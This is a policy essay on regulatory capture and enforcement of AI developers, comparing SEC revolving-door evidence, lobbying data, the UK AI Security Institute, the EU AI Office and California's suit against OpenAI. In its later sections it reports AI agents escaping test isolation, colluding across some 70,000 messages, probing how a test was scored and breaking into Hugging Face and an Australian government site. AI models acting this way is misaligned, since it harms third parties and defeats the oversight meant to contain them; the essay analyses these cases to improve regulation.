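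The study's largest gap is that it covers only what happens after the SEC files charges. It would miss a lawyer who helped a future employer by quietly dropping an investigation, because the SEC does not release data on companies it investigated but never charged. The study also leaves out rule-making and the agency's leaders, and it measures averages, which could hide a few serious favours. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) describes the research on whether departing staff have weakened SEC enforcement as inconclusive.

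The result may not carry over to AI for another reason. The SEC lawyers moved to law firms, which did not pay the damages and could profit from hiring someone their clients feared. An official at an AI regulator would probably move to a developer that her own decisions had helped or hurt. She would also find it harder to demonstrate her toughness if the test results were secret. And because she would have only a handful of possible employers, offending one could rule out a large share of the jobs open to her.

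*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) examines the attitudes of Australian nursing home inspectors as well as their enforcement. It identifies three separate kinds of capture among inspectors: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes had in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes to enforcement, while those who hoped for an industry job were more likely to show the other two kinds of capture.

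But neither the inspectors' attitudes nor their career histories did much to explain how tough their enforcement was. A survey that found regulators sympathetic to AI companies would therefore be weak evidence that they were approving dangerous models. The tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave the agency. If AI regulators follow the same pattern, an agency could become softer as its tougher staff left, even if nobody's views changed.

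### What this implies for cooling-off rules

A cooling-off rule makes officials wait before they take certain jobs or contact their old agency. *Revolving Doors* (2021) lists mandatory cooling-off periods for senior officials among the most common legal remedies for capture. These rules vary greatly in strictness. The watchdog group POGO reports in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that former senior SEC officials may not represent clients before the commission for one year, but they can work for a law firm and advise its clients behind the scenes.

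The SEC findings support narrow rules, such as a ban on contacting former colleagues, over a ban on industry jobs. A contact ban makes an official's friendships less valuable to an employer without making her expertise less valuable, so she still has a reason to become good at her job and has less reason to please people. A ban on taking the job removes both incentives. deHaan and colleagues share Laffont and Tirole's concern that closing the revolving door would make it harder to recruit good people.

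Makkai and Braithwaite go further and call restrictions on movement in either direction between regulator and industry a flawed policy. In their view, capture depends on an inspector's situation, so the remedy should change that situation. Their rejection of these restrictions is too sweeping for AI, where the jobs are few and the possible rewards enormous, but their argument does suggest rules tied to particular decisions. For example, an official who is negotiating a job with a developer could be required to disclose it and hand over any case involving that developer.

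People who arrive from industry need a different rule. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results for SEC lawyers who had come from private firms, although that sample was smaller. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports that favouritism towards a former employer fades over time. A regulator could therefore hire an engineer from Google DeepMind and let her work on other companies' models from the start, but keep her off DeepMind's for her first few years.

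Khuzami, the former SEC enforcement director whose move POGO was criticising, had defended the revolving door by citing a study of SEC lawyers' careers. POGO replied that the revolving door's subtle effects may not show up in numbers. This is a fair objection to assuming the practice is harmless, but it isn't evidence of harm.

### What AI policy experts report

Comparable career data do not exist for AI regulators, most of which are new or not yet created. In the main early study, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who had watched the policy process, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank employees, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy, invited additions, and asked which mattered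 most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Deciding which problems and solutions policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing research through money, computing power and jobs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding unhelpful facts and publicising helpful ones |
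| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from politicians' respect for successful technologists |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing how the press covers AI |

Agenda-setting came first because it can settle an argument before officials start writing a rule. Interviewees said that companies told policymakers the United States would lose an arms race with China if it regulated general-purpose AI. Companies also published their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which one expert thought were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues note that this kind of agenda-setting is not always harmful. A voluntary policy can give a legislature something useful to copy, but it may also lead the legislature to compare every proposal with what companies have already agreed to do.

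Academic capture affects the experts a government would rely on to check the companies' claims. Universities cannot afford the computers needed to study the largest models, so researchers often need a company's help. A former congressional staffer said companies can also support people who already agree with them, so they don't need to change anyone's mind. An academic supported this way may be entirely honest, but the debate still ends up with more people on the company's side than it would have had otherwise.

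Some of the best examples concern access to policymakers. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, and Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum. In Europe, Cédric O, a former French digital minister, joined the French AI developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Both cases show that companies hired people with useful connections, but neither alone shows that a decision changed as a result.

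The interviews are a good guide to what well-placed observers had noticed, but the counts do not measure each channel's strength. An expert who saw one decisive meeting and another who saw fifty useless ones would each add one to the total for advocacy. Showing interviewees a list also makes them more likely to mention what is on it. They rarely discussed enforcement, probably because there was none yet to observe.

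Most interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, although many worried about the industry's influence. Wei and colleagues warn against declaring capture while the rules are still under debate. Their warning was sensible in early 2024 and still is for a US federal regulator that does not yet exist.

### What a count of news articles adds

Birhane and colleagues drew on existing research and media reports to build a more detailed list of tactics, with 27 mechanisms in five categories. They checked the list on 25 news articles, then applied it to 75 from Reuters, and found 249 instances of the mechanisms across all 100. According to the team's own summary, AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, the articles date from around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits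 in the UK, South Korea and France.

The two most common categories were influence over public debate and "elusion of law", the team's term for both violations and contentious readings of laws on copyright, privacy, competition and labour. The three most frequent justifications were claims that regulation stifles innovation, complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest. These findings agree with the interviews on the importance of agenda-setting, even though the two methods are quite different.

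The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods favour tactics that outsiders can see. A chief executive wants reporters to quote his prediction that regulation will destroy innovation, but not his private request to a minister for an exemption. The choice of articles also matters, because summits prompt speeches about innovation. A sample taken around court cases or elections might have produced a different ranking.

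The figure of 249 counts appearances of a mechanism in articles, not captured decisions. A company that defends a disputed reading of copyright law could add to the count and then win in court because its reading was correct. Birhane and colleagues say their study does not try to quantify how much capture occurs, yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their coding cannot support that judgement on its own.

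### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbying totals have the opposite weakness, because they are easy to compare but reveal very little about what was discussed. Wei and colleagues report that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington. One interviewee said that 77% of the AI meetings registered by senior members of the European Commission that year were with industry. These figures are now old, but the imbalance is so large that an official who met everyone who asked would still have heard mostly from companies.

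The industry has since moved further into elections. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later backed a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Birhane and colleagues describe pledges of tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. They also cite Elon Musk's $250 million in support of pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election. Musk owns an AI company, but he had many other reasons to want Trump to win, so counting the whole sum as spending on AI policy would be misleading.

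Spending on lobbying does not reliably determine policy. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although large technology companies had lobbied for the moratorium and had more to spend than the state officials and child-safety groups opposing it. President Trump later signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. Companies that lose in the legislature can still lobby the executive, so the Senate vote alone does not show that the lobbying failed.

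Spending totals also don't show the direction of causation. A donor may change a politician's mind or help elect someone who already agreed. Companies may also spend the most when they expect to lose. A better test would track specific industry requests, including those that governments refused, and check which became law without support from outside the industry.

### Whether safety rules are especially easy to capture

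Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, a 2025 article in *AI & Society*, that AI is particularly susceptible to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* cites his article for its three warning signs: rapid innovation, superior information and concentrated resources. The R Street Institute argues that sincere safety advocates can increase the risk of capture by persuading legislators who know little about AI to concentrate on possible harms. This creates demand for rules whose details industry experts can then shape in their employers' favour.

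The argument is a good reason to worry about who writes the technical details of a safety rule, but a much weaker reason to have no rule. The same three features would also help companies prevent regulation or remove its substance, so capture is a risk with or without regulation. For example, a developer with better information than the government can exaggerate the cost of a safety test just as easily as it can design a test that only large companies can afford.

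Companies that want no rules can use the fear of capture to argue against regulation. Carpenter and Moss complain that people who allege capture often demand the abolition of a rule or agency without asking whether reform would work. They suspect that some of the fatalism about capture is strategic. They also describe how easily research turns into advocacy. In 2002 the economist Simeon Djankov and colleagues concluded that strict rules on starting a business mainly benefited politicians and bureaucrats. Djankov and his World Bank colleagues then set up a programme that urged countries to relax such rules. The rules may well have been bad, but Carpenter and Moss object that the original study allowed only for good regulation and captured regulation, when most real rules lie between the two.

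A warning about capture deserves more attention if it comes with a proposed fix. For example, someone who fears that licensing will exclude start-ups can suggest exempting small models or having the government pay for tests. A company that rejects every such fix probably objects to regulation itself.

### Testing the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suits the three-part test because it applies an existing law, the AI Act. The code sets out how developers can comply with the Act, and companies helped draft it. Birhane and colleagues, citing earlier work, say the code weakened over successive drafts until protections for human rights became optional.

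The first part of the test is fairly easy to meet. ProMarket published Carpenter's suggestion that a statute's purpose can stand for the public interest, and the AI Act's stated purpose includes a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. A critic can therefore argue that a code under the Act should require developers to deal with risks to those rights. This argument is open to challenge, as the test requires, because the Act also aims to promote the use of AI, and a defender of the code could say that its drafters were balancing the two aims.

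There is reasonable evidence for the second part. A protection becomes weaker when it goes from compulsory in an early draft to optional in a later one, and repeated weakening fits Carpenter and Moss's requirement that the shift be consistent. But the first draft may have gone beyond what the law required. To establish this part, a critic would have to show that the final code protects people less well than the Act was meant to, even after taking into account the other European laws that protect the same rights.

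The third part remains unproved. Companies took part and had an interest in lighter duties, and industry groups had already fought the regulation of general-purpose models while the Act was being negotiated. This establishes action and motive, but not that companies knowingly pushed the code away from the public interest, or that the human-rights provisions would have stayed compulsory without their involvement. European officials had their own reasons to want lighter rules. Birhane and colleagues themselves note that the Commission's president had called for deregulation and that German authorities wanted to stay attractive to technology companies. Industry may have persuaded them earlier, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

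Researchers could get better evidence of causation by comparing each draft with the comments that companies, civil-society groups and governments had submitted on the previous draft. The case that companies caused the human-rights provisions to weaken would be much stronger if only companies had asked for the change and the new wording was close to theirs, and weaker if several governments had asked for it first. Proof of intent would probably still require the companies' internal records, which outsiders can read only with the companies' consent or the legal power to demand them.

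## Investigative powers against expertise

A legal right to read a developer's files is of little use to an official who cannot understand them. The SEC could demand records and testimony from Bernard Madoff and still missed his fraud for years. An AI regulator therefore needs expertise as well as investigative powers, and two prominent public bodies differ widely in both. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a large technical staff but cannot compel anyone to cooperate. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, test models and fine companies, but it has had those powers only since August 2026.

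### Seven powers, from weakest to strongest

*Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) distinguishes investigators that rely on public material or the company's goodwill from those with a legal right to its internal documents, data and audits. There are several steps between the two, which the table orders by how far each lets a regulator go against a developer's wishes.

| Power | What it reveals about a developer | Expertise needed to use it |
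|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Whatever the developer chooses to show, such as a model shortly before release | Enough testing skill to use limited time well and notice what is missing |
| Compulsory reports | Facts that the law lists in advance, such as test results and serious incidents | The ability to write useful reporting rules and spot implausible answers |
| Document demands | Internal records, including warnings that never reached an official report | Knowledge of which records developers keep and what to ask for |
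| Interviews | Who knew about a problem, who overruled them and what nobody wrote down | Skill in questioning, and enough engineering to follow up an evasive answer |
| Inspection | Whether the safeguards described on paper exist and staff use them | Computer security and software engineering |
| Testing the model | How the model behaves, including with its safeguards off | AI research, and knowledge of the specific danger, such as cyberattacks |
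| Orders to stop | Little directly, but the developer has to produce evidence to get the order lifted | Judgement about whether the danger justifies the cost of delay |

A compulsory report contains only information that the law requires and the company has. If a developer never tests whether its new model can write cyberattacks with the safeguards off, it can truthfully report that it found no dangerous results. A demand for documents might turn up an email from an engineer who asked for that test and was refused, but only if the regulator thinks to ask for emails about tests that were never run. A demand for "all safety records" would be easier to write but could bring in millions of pages that nobody at the agency has time to read.

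The law's wording also affects what a regulator can ask for. Stix notes that an investigator with a broad remit may have to give more justification for each step, while one that checks a narrow legal requirement has a clearer idea of what its powers cover.

Interviews matter because employees often know things that are not in the files but are reluctant to volunteer them. Former employees of AI companies told a House of Commons committee in 2026 about commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. An engineer who must answer an official's question is in a safer position than one who contacts the regulator on her own initiative.

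Testers can be given different levels of access to a model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that everyone use the same three terms for these levels. With black-box access, testers can only send the model requests and read its answers, as an ordinary customer does. White-box access lets them examine the model's inner workings, including the numerical weights that determine its behaviour, and grey-box access lies in between. Each step up requires scarcer skills, so a regulator with white-box access but nobody who can analyse a model's internals would learn little more than a customer could.

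A regulator also cannot hire all the skills it needs from AI companies. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which set out the plan for AISI in 2023, argued that only governments can test for some national-security dangers, because the tests depend on very sensitive knowledge. An engineer from a frontier developer may know how to question a model about weapons but be unable to tell whether its answer would work.

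The power to order a developer to stop requires the least investigation and is the easiest to misuse. A regulator that can't tell a dangerous model from a harmless one can still block both, but it would probably hesitate to block either, because the developer would challenge the order and know far more about the evidence.

Broad safety rules take more expertise to enforce than specific ones. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as a required test procedure, with broad principles, such as a duty to make models safe. Specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, because the risks are poorly understood and regulators know too little to write good detailed rules. But an official applying a broad principle has to judge whether a company's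 unfamiliar safety method is good enough, which is harder than checking whether it followed a list. The paper accepts that principles cost more to enforce and calls for governments to build up regulatory capacity urgently. If a government adopted principles before hiring people with the expertise to apply them, companies would in effect decide for themselves what "safe" meant.

### What expertise is worth

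Some invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. The following formula is an illustration devised for this comparison, and no study has measured its terms:

chance that the regulator finds a breach and acts on it = a × u × w

Here a is the share of the evidence the regulator can reach, u is the chance that it recognises the breach in that evidence, and w is the chance that it is then willing to act on it.

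For a regulator with strong legal powers (a = 0.9), few technical staff (u = 0.2) and no ties to the industry (w = 0.9), the result is 0.16, or about one breach in six. More legal power would hardly help, since even perfect access (a = 1) would raise the result only to 0.18.

Suppose the regulator hires engineers from the companies it oversees. They recognise far more breaches, which raises u to 0.6, but some of them are reluctant to punish former colleagues, so w falls to 0.5. The result rises to 0.27, so the regulator acts on more breaches than before even though it ignores half of those it recognises. Hiring them stops helping only when w falls below 0.30, because 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.30 gives the original 0.16.

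| Regulator | a | u | w | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong powers, few experts | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| The same regulator after hiring from industry | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| The same, with new staff kept off their former employers' cases | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.38 |
| Many experts, access only by consent | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.19 |

The case for hiring from industry weakens as an agency gains expertise. If u is already 0.5 and new recruits would raise it only to 0.6, hiring them is no longer worthwhile once w falls below 0.75. A new regulator with almost no technical staff should therefore worry less than an established one about where its engineers used to work. The assumed fall in w from 0.9 to 0.5 is probably too large, judging by the SEC's experience with lawyers from private firms, although AI engineers may have stronger ties to a much smaller group of employers.

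A regulator can rarely change one of the three numbers without affecting the others. Experts know which records to ask for, so a higher u tends to raise a. Officials who are sure of their evidence may also be more willing to act on it. The formula treats the numbers as independent, so it understates the value of expertise.

The formula also assumes that evidence of a breach is equally likely to be anywhere. A company hiding a breach would keep the evidence in the tenth that the regulator can't reach, so the true value of a for a deliberate breach could be far below 0.9. The formula leaves out false alarms, which an inexperienced regulator would presumably raise more often. Finally, it assumes that the regulator has the legal authority to act. If it doesn't, somebody else must take the last step, however willing the regulator is.

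### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as a research organisation inside government. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. Its US counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The UK's science and technology department, DSIT, says AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Other countries' institutes and independent evaluators use its free testing software, Inspect.

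The money has bought expertise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and that it has drawn top technical people into government although it pays less than the private sector. Several of its leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

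AISI is the nearest real example of the formula's bottom row. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists the lack of regulatory powers as a defining feature of the first institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan. It cites some analysts who worry that these institutes' productive closeness to industry could affect their impartiality. AISI has published at least one uncomfortable finding about a company it depends on, a post on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The post came after Anthropic had admitted that its agents had escaped from tests and breached other organisations, so it is only modest evidence of AISI's independence. Publishing a damaging finding that the company had tried to keep quiet would be stronger evidence.

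People also move from British public bodies towards the industry. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, intended to remain chair of ARIA, the public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI, while holding a new global lobbying role at Anthropic. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). ARIA does not regulate AI companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like it to become AISI's partner in developing new ways to verify AI systems, which would make any conflict more serious.

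### Seventeen days without new models

AISI's dependence on consent became a practical problem in September 2026. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that only approved partners could use. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic had let similar US bodies test the model first, but not AISI. The article described this as the first time AISI had been excluded from an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told Parliament that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access. Just a week earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release.

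Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior US official's explanation that "they're American companies". British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access generally. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

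The interruption lasted only seventeen days. Narayan had lobbied to end it, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping to bring ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* places the King's gathering at Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland. A safety regulator should not need a royal gathering to get access to the product it checks. When asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports.

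AISI can still test most models after their release, since anyone can use them. It can't do this with a model like Mythos 5.1, which developers restrict to chosen partners because of what it can do. An institute that depends on developers' consent could therefore lose access to the models that most need an outside check.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. It stated that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

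### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and oversees companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market. Four articles of the AI Act contain most of its powers over them:

- **Article 91** lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- **Article 92** lets the office evaluate a model if the documents are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, and appoint independent experts to help.
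- **Article 93** lets the Commission require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- **Article 101** sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million.

The fines apply to misleading answers and refusals of access as well as to breaches of the safety rules. Without fines for refusing, a company with a dangerous test result might be better off withholding it. Developers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the office. But these four articles do not let officials enter a developer's premises or make its engineers answer questions, so the EU has strong powers over models and documents and weaker ones over people.

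The office can open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it demands information or changes, and the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This could fix a problem in weeks where a formal case might take years. It also gives the company a chance to define the problem in private, which is risky if the officials understand less than its engineers do.

One answer to that imbalance is the scientific panel of independent experts that the Act creates to advise the office. The panel can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, which may lead to an evaluation, and can ask the Commission to demand information. Outside experts can see risks that an understaffed office has missed. But Stix points out that a body that consults outsiders still needs staff who know what to ask them.

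The office had €46.5 million in setup funding, according to Araujo and colleagues, and one of its units deals specifically with AI safety. AISI receives more than that every year and has a narrower job, since the office also has to write guidance, coordinate with national authorities and enforce a long law. The comparison is rough because a setup sum is not an annual budget.

Until 2 August 2026 the office could not fine anyone, so it had to rely on persuasion, chiefly through the code of practice for general-purpose models. Four months of enforcement is too short a period to judge the office, since even an aggressive regulator would need longer to build a case that could survive a frontier developer's court challenge. Its use of Article 92, which lets it evaluate models itself, will be a better early sign than the number of fines. Such evaluations would begin to build expertise that the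 developer doesn't control, while only requesting documents would leave the office dependent on the developer's own tests.

### Whether testers should also enforce

The Commons committee wants a new UK regulator that is separate from AISI, rather than one body with both AISI's staff and the AI Office's powers. The regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, and delay or ban a model's release. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept.

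Expertise and investigative powers may be better kept in separate bodies. Engineers may speak more freely to researchers who cannot fine their employer, and some of the people AISI recruits would probably rather do research than prepare court cases. Laffont and Martimort's work on divided regulators also suggests that two bodies are harder for a company to win over than one.

But a separate regulator could have investigative powers and lack the expertise to use them. Stix observes that a body which both develops and investigates rules understands exceptionally well what compliance looks like, while a separate investigator may have to keep relying on others for that knowledge. If AISI obtained a test result under a confidentiality agreement and could not share it, the regulator might approve a model that the government's own scientists knew to be dangerous. A law that separates the regulator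 from AISI should therefore give AISI a right of access and a duty to share its findings with the regulator. This would make companies a little less frank with AISI, but what they tell AISI is of little use if the regulator never learns it.

British legislation would have limited reach. The committee notes that firms based in the US and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A UK law could make testing a condition of selling to British customers, but a developer that received conflicting orders from London and Washington might release its model later in Britain or not at all. The EU has more leverage because its market is larger, but it could face the same conflict.

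The government has begun to seek some powers anyway. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and the review of serious incidents. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says a new clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. But at the end of November, the prime minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

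### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

Given this order of events, even a law requiring OpenAI to report such incidents within an hour of discovering them would have produced no report before 20 July. To learn sooner, a regulator would have needed to check in advance whether OpenAI was monitoring its agents well enough to notice an escape. That requires inspectors who understand how developers run such tests, or outside examiners already working inside the company.

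After 20 July, the question was who could make OpenAI explain what had happened. The United States had no federal AI safety regulator, although Congress and law-enforcement agencies can demand records in an investigation. Hugging Face could have sued to obtain documents, but that is slow. AISI had no legal right to an explanation.

The EU's enforcement powers took effect 13 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. Even then, OpenAI could have disputed whether the Act applied, because the Act's duties cover models that a company places on the EU market, and the break-in began in a test with an unreleased model. The Commons committee includes the same weakness in the ten gaps it lists, under controls on training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release.

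Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from investigations by two private research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published reports alongside OpenAI's on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR also concluded that they seemed mainly interested in understanding how the test was scored, and less in stealing the answers.

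Reaching that conclusion meant reading a vast number of machine-written messages and judging what the agents were trying to do, which required expertise that few governments have. A police investigator with a warrant for the same records could have established that a break-in occurred without being able to explain why, and knowing why matters for preventing another.

But METR and Redwood had no legal power to demand evidence. They could examine OpenAI's records only because OpenAI allowed it, and it could have refused or chosen someone else, so they depended on the company even if their conclusions were entirely independent. If an important record had been missing, they could have complained in public but not forced OpenAI to produce it. The reports are therefore good evidence about the material the investigators saw, but weaker evidence that they saw everything important. OpenAI deserves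 some credit for letting outsiders publish embarrassing findings, but a company facing a worse scandal might not do the same.

Politicians had to ask basic questions. On 4 September, more than six weeks after OpenAI had identified its agents, Onwurah wrote to Narayan asking what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought them adequate. The Commons committee's November report partly answered her question by listing the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of the gaps.

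### The Australian case

An OpenAI agent also accessed information without authorisation on an Australian government website, in an incident involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Narayan mentioned the case in his October speech when he announced that Britain would develop procedures for containing incidents with AI agents and supporting the people affected.

Here the target was a government, which had its own security staff and an obvious reason to find out what had happened. Even so, neither the website's owner nor the AI developer can reconstruct such a break-in alone, because each has only part of the evidence. The owner can check its logs to see what an intruder opened, but the logs may not show that the intruder was an AI agent or which company was running it. The developer has the agent's instructions and the record of its actions, but may not realise that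 one of the thousands of sites the agent visited was off limits.

Australia can pass a law requiring developers to report such access, but the records and most of the people who understand them will usually be in another country. Working agreements between regulators would help, because a body with legal power over the developer could then obtain the records and share them with the government whose site an agent had entered. A reporting duty should also require the company to tell the victim directly, as soon as it knows. A regulator may need weeks to decide whether anybody broke the law, but a website's owner needs to know the same day which records an intruder has seen.

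## Police-style enforcement bodies

A police-style body acts only once it suspects a breach, so a developer doesn't need its permission to release a model. In the United States, the main bodies of this kind now looking at AI are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states.

### From complaint to penalty

California's action over the Hugging Face break-in has already gone through most stages of a typical case. A case usually begins with news of an incident, which can come from a victim, a whistleblower, a rival or a legally required report. In this case, Hugging Face and OpenAI had both publicly disclosed the break-in in July. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September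 and appealed to the public for tips. An investigative subpoena compels a company to provide evidence before anyone has sued it.

Investigators then compare the evidence with the law and with what the company told the public. They can drop the case, negotiate a settlement or go to court. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he alleges that the company deceived people about its safety practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers the community as a whole. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

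The lawsuit came four months after the break-in, which is quick for a legal case but slow compared with the pace of AI development. OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in that time, and there can be no penalty until a court finds a breach or the two sides settle.

Enforcement bodies often settle, as the SEC does in accounting cases. Settling saves both sides the cost of a trial, but they negotiate the terms privately. In 2025 California Attorney General Bonta ended a long investigation of OpenAI's restructuring plans after negotiating concessions. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists protection for charitable assets, a promise to prioritise safety and a commitment to stay in California. Staying keeps the company within reach of the state's courts, but it also keeps jobs and tax revenue there, which is a different goal from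 safety. About a year later Bonta sued OpenAI, blaming a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If his allegations are right, the promise to prioritise safety achieved little.

### What distance from the industry prevents

Investigators usually meet a company after something has gone wrong, and their next case may concern a bank or a supermarket. They have little time to befriend AI engineers or adopt their view of risk. The company also has little reason to offer them favours, because it cannot know who will handle its next case and has no routine approvals to request. Cultural capture should therefore be weaker than in a body whose staff deal with the same few developers every day. However, investigators may know very little about AI when a case begins.

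A generalist investigator will get much of her help with the technology from the developer she is investigating. The developer's engineers can explain the logs, and its lawyers can hire specialists to argue that a bad test result was normal. The agency can hire specialists too, but many of them will have worked for developers or will need access to developers' models. A generalist who isn't sure of her evidence may accept a weak settlement to avoid losing in court.

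Political control is probably a bigger risk than enforcers' later careers, since the evidence on SEC lawyers suggests that hoping for a law-firm job can make enforcers tougher. An elected attorney general or a presidential appointee can close a case even if the investigators are honest, and California has a financial reason to go easy on AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that the industry brought $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026. Half was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta sued anyway, so financial dependence does not always stop an enforcer, though we can't tell from one lawsuit whether the state chose not to bring other cases.

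### When a fine deters

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from the breach.

Suppose a developer has a turnover of $40 billion and a 20% chance of getting caught if it skips a compulsory safety test. A fine of 3% of turnover, the EU's maximum rate, would be $1.2 billion, so the expected fine is $240 million. If fines are capped at $1 million, the expected fine is at most $200,000. If skipping the test would earn the developer an extra $100 million, only the first fine would deter it. The capped fine would fail even if the developer were certain to get caught.

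Making a company give up its profits, as Bonta proposes, is not enough by itself to deter a breach. If the hypothetical developer loses its gain one time in five, it can still expect to keep 80% of it on average. A court would have to add a fine of more than four times the gain to deter the breach.

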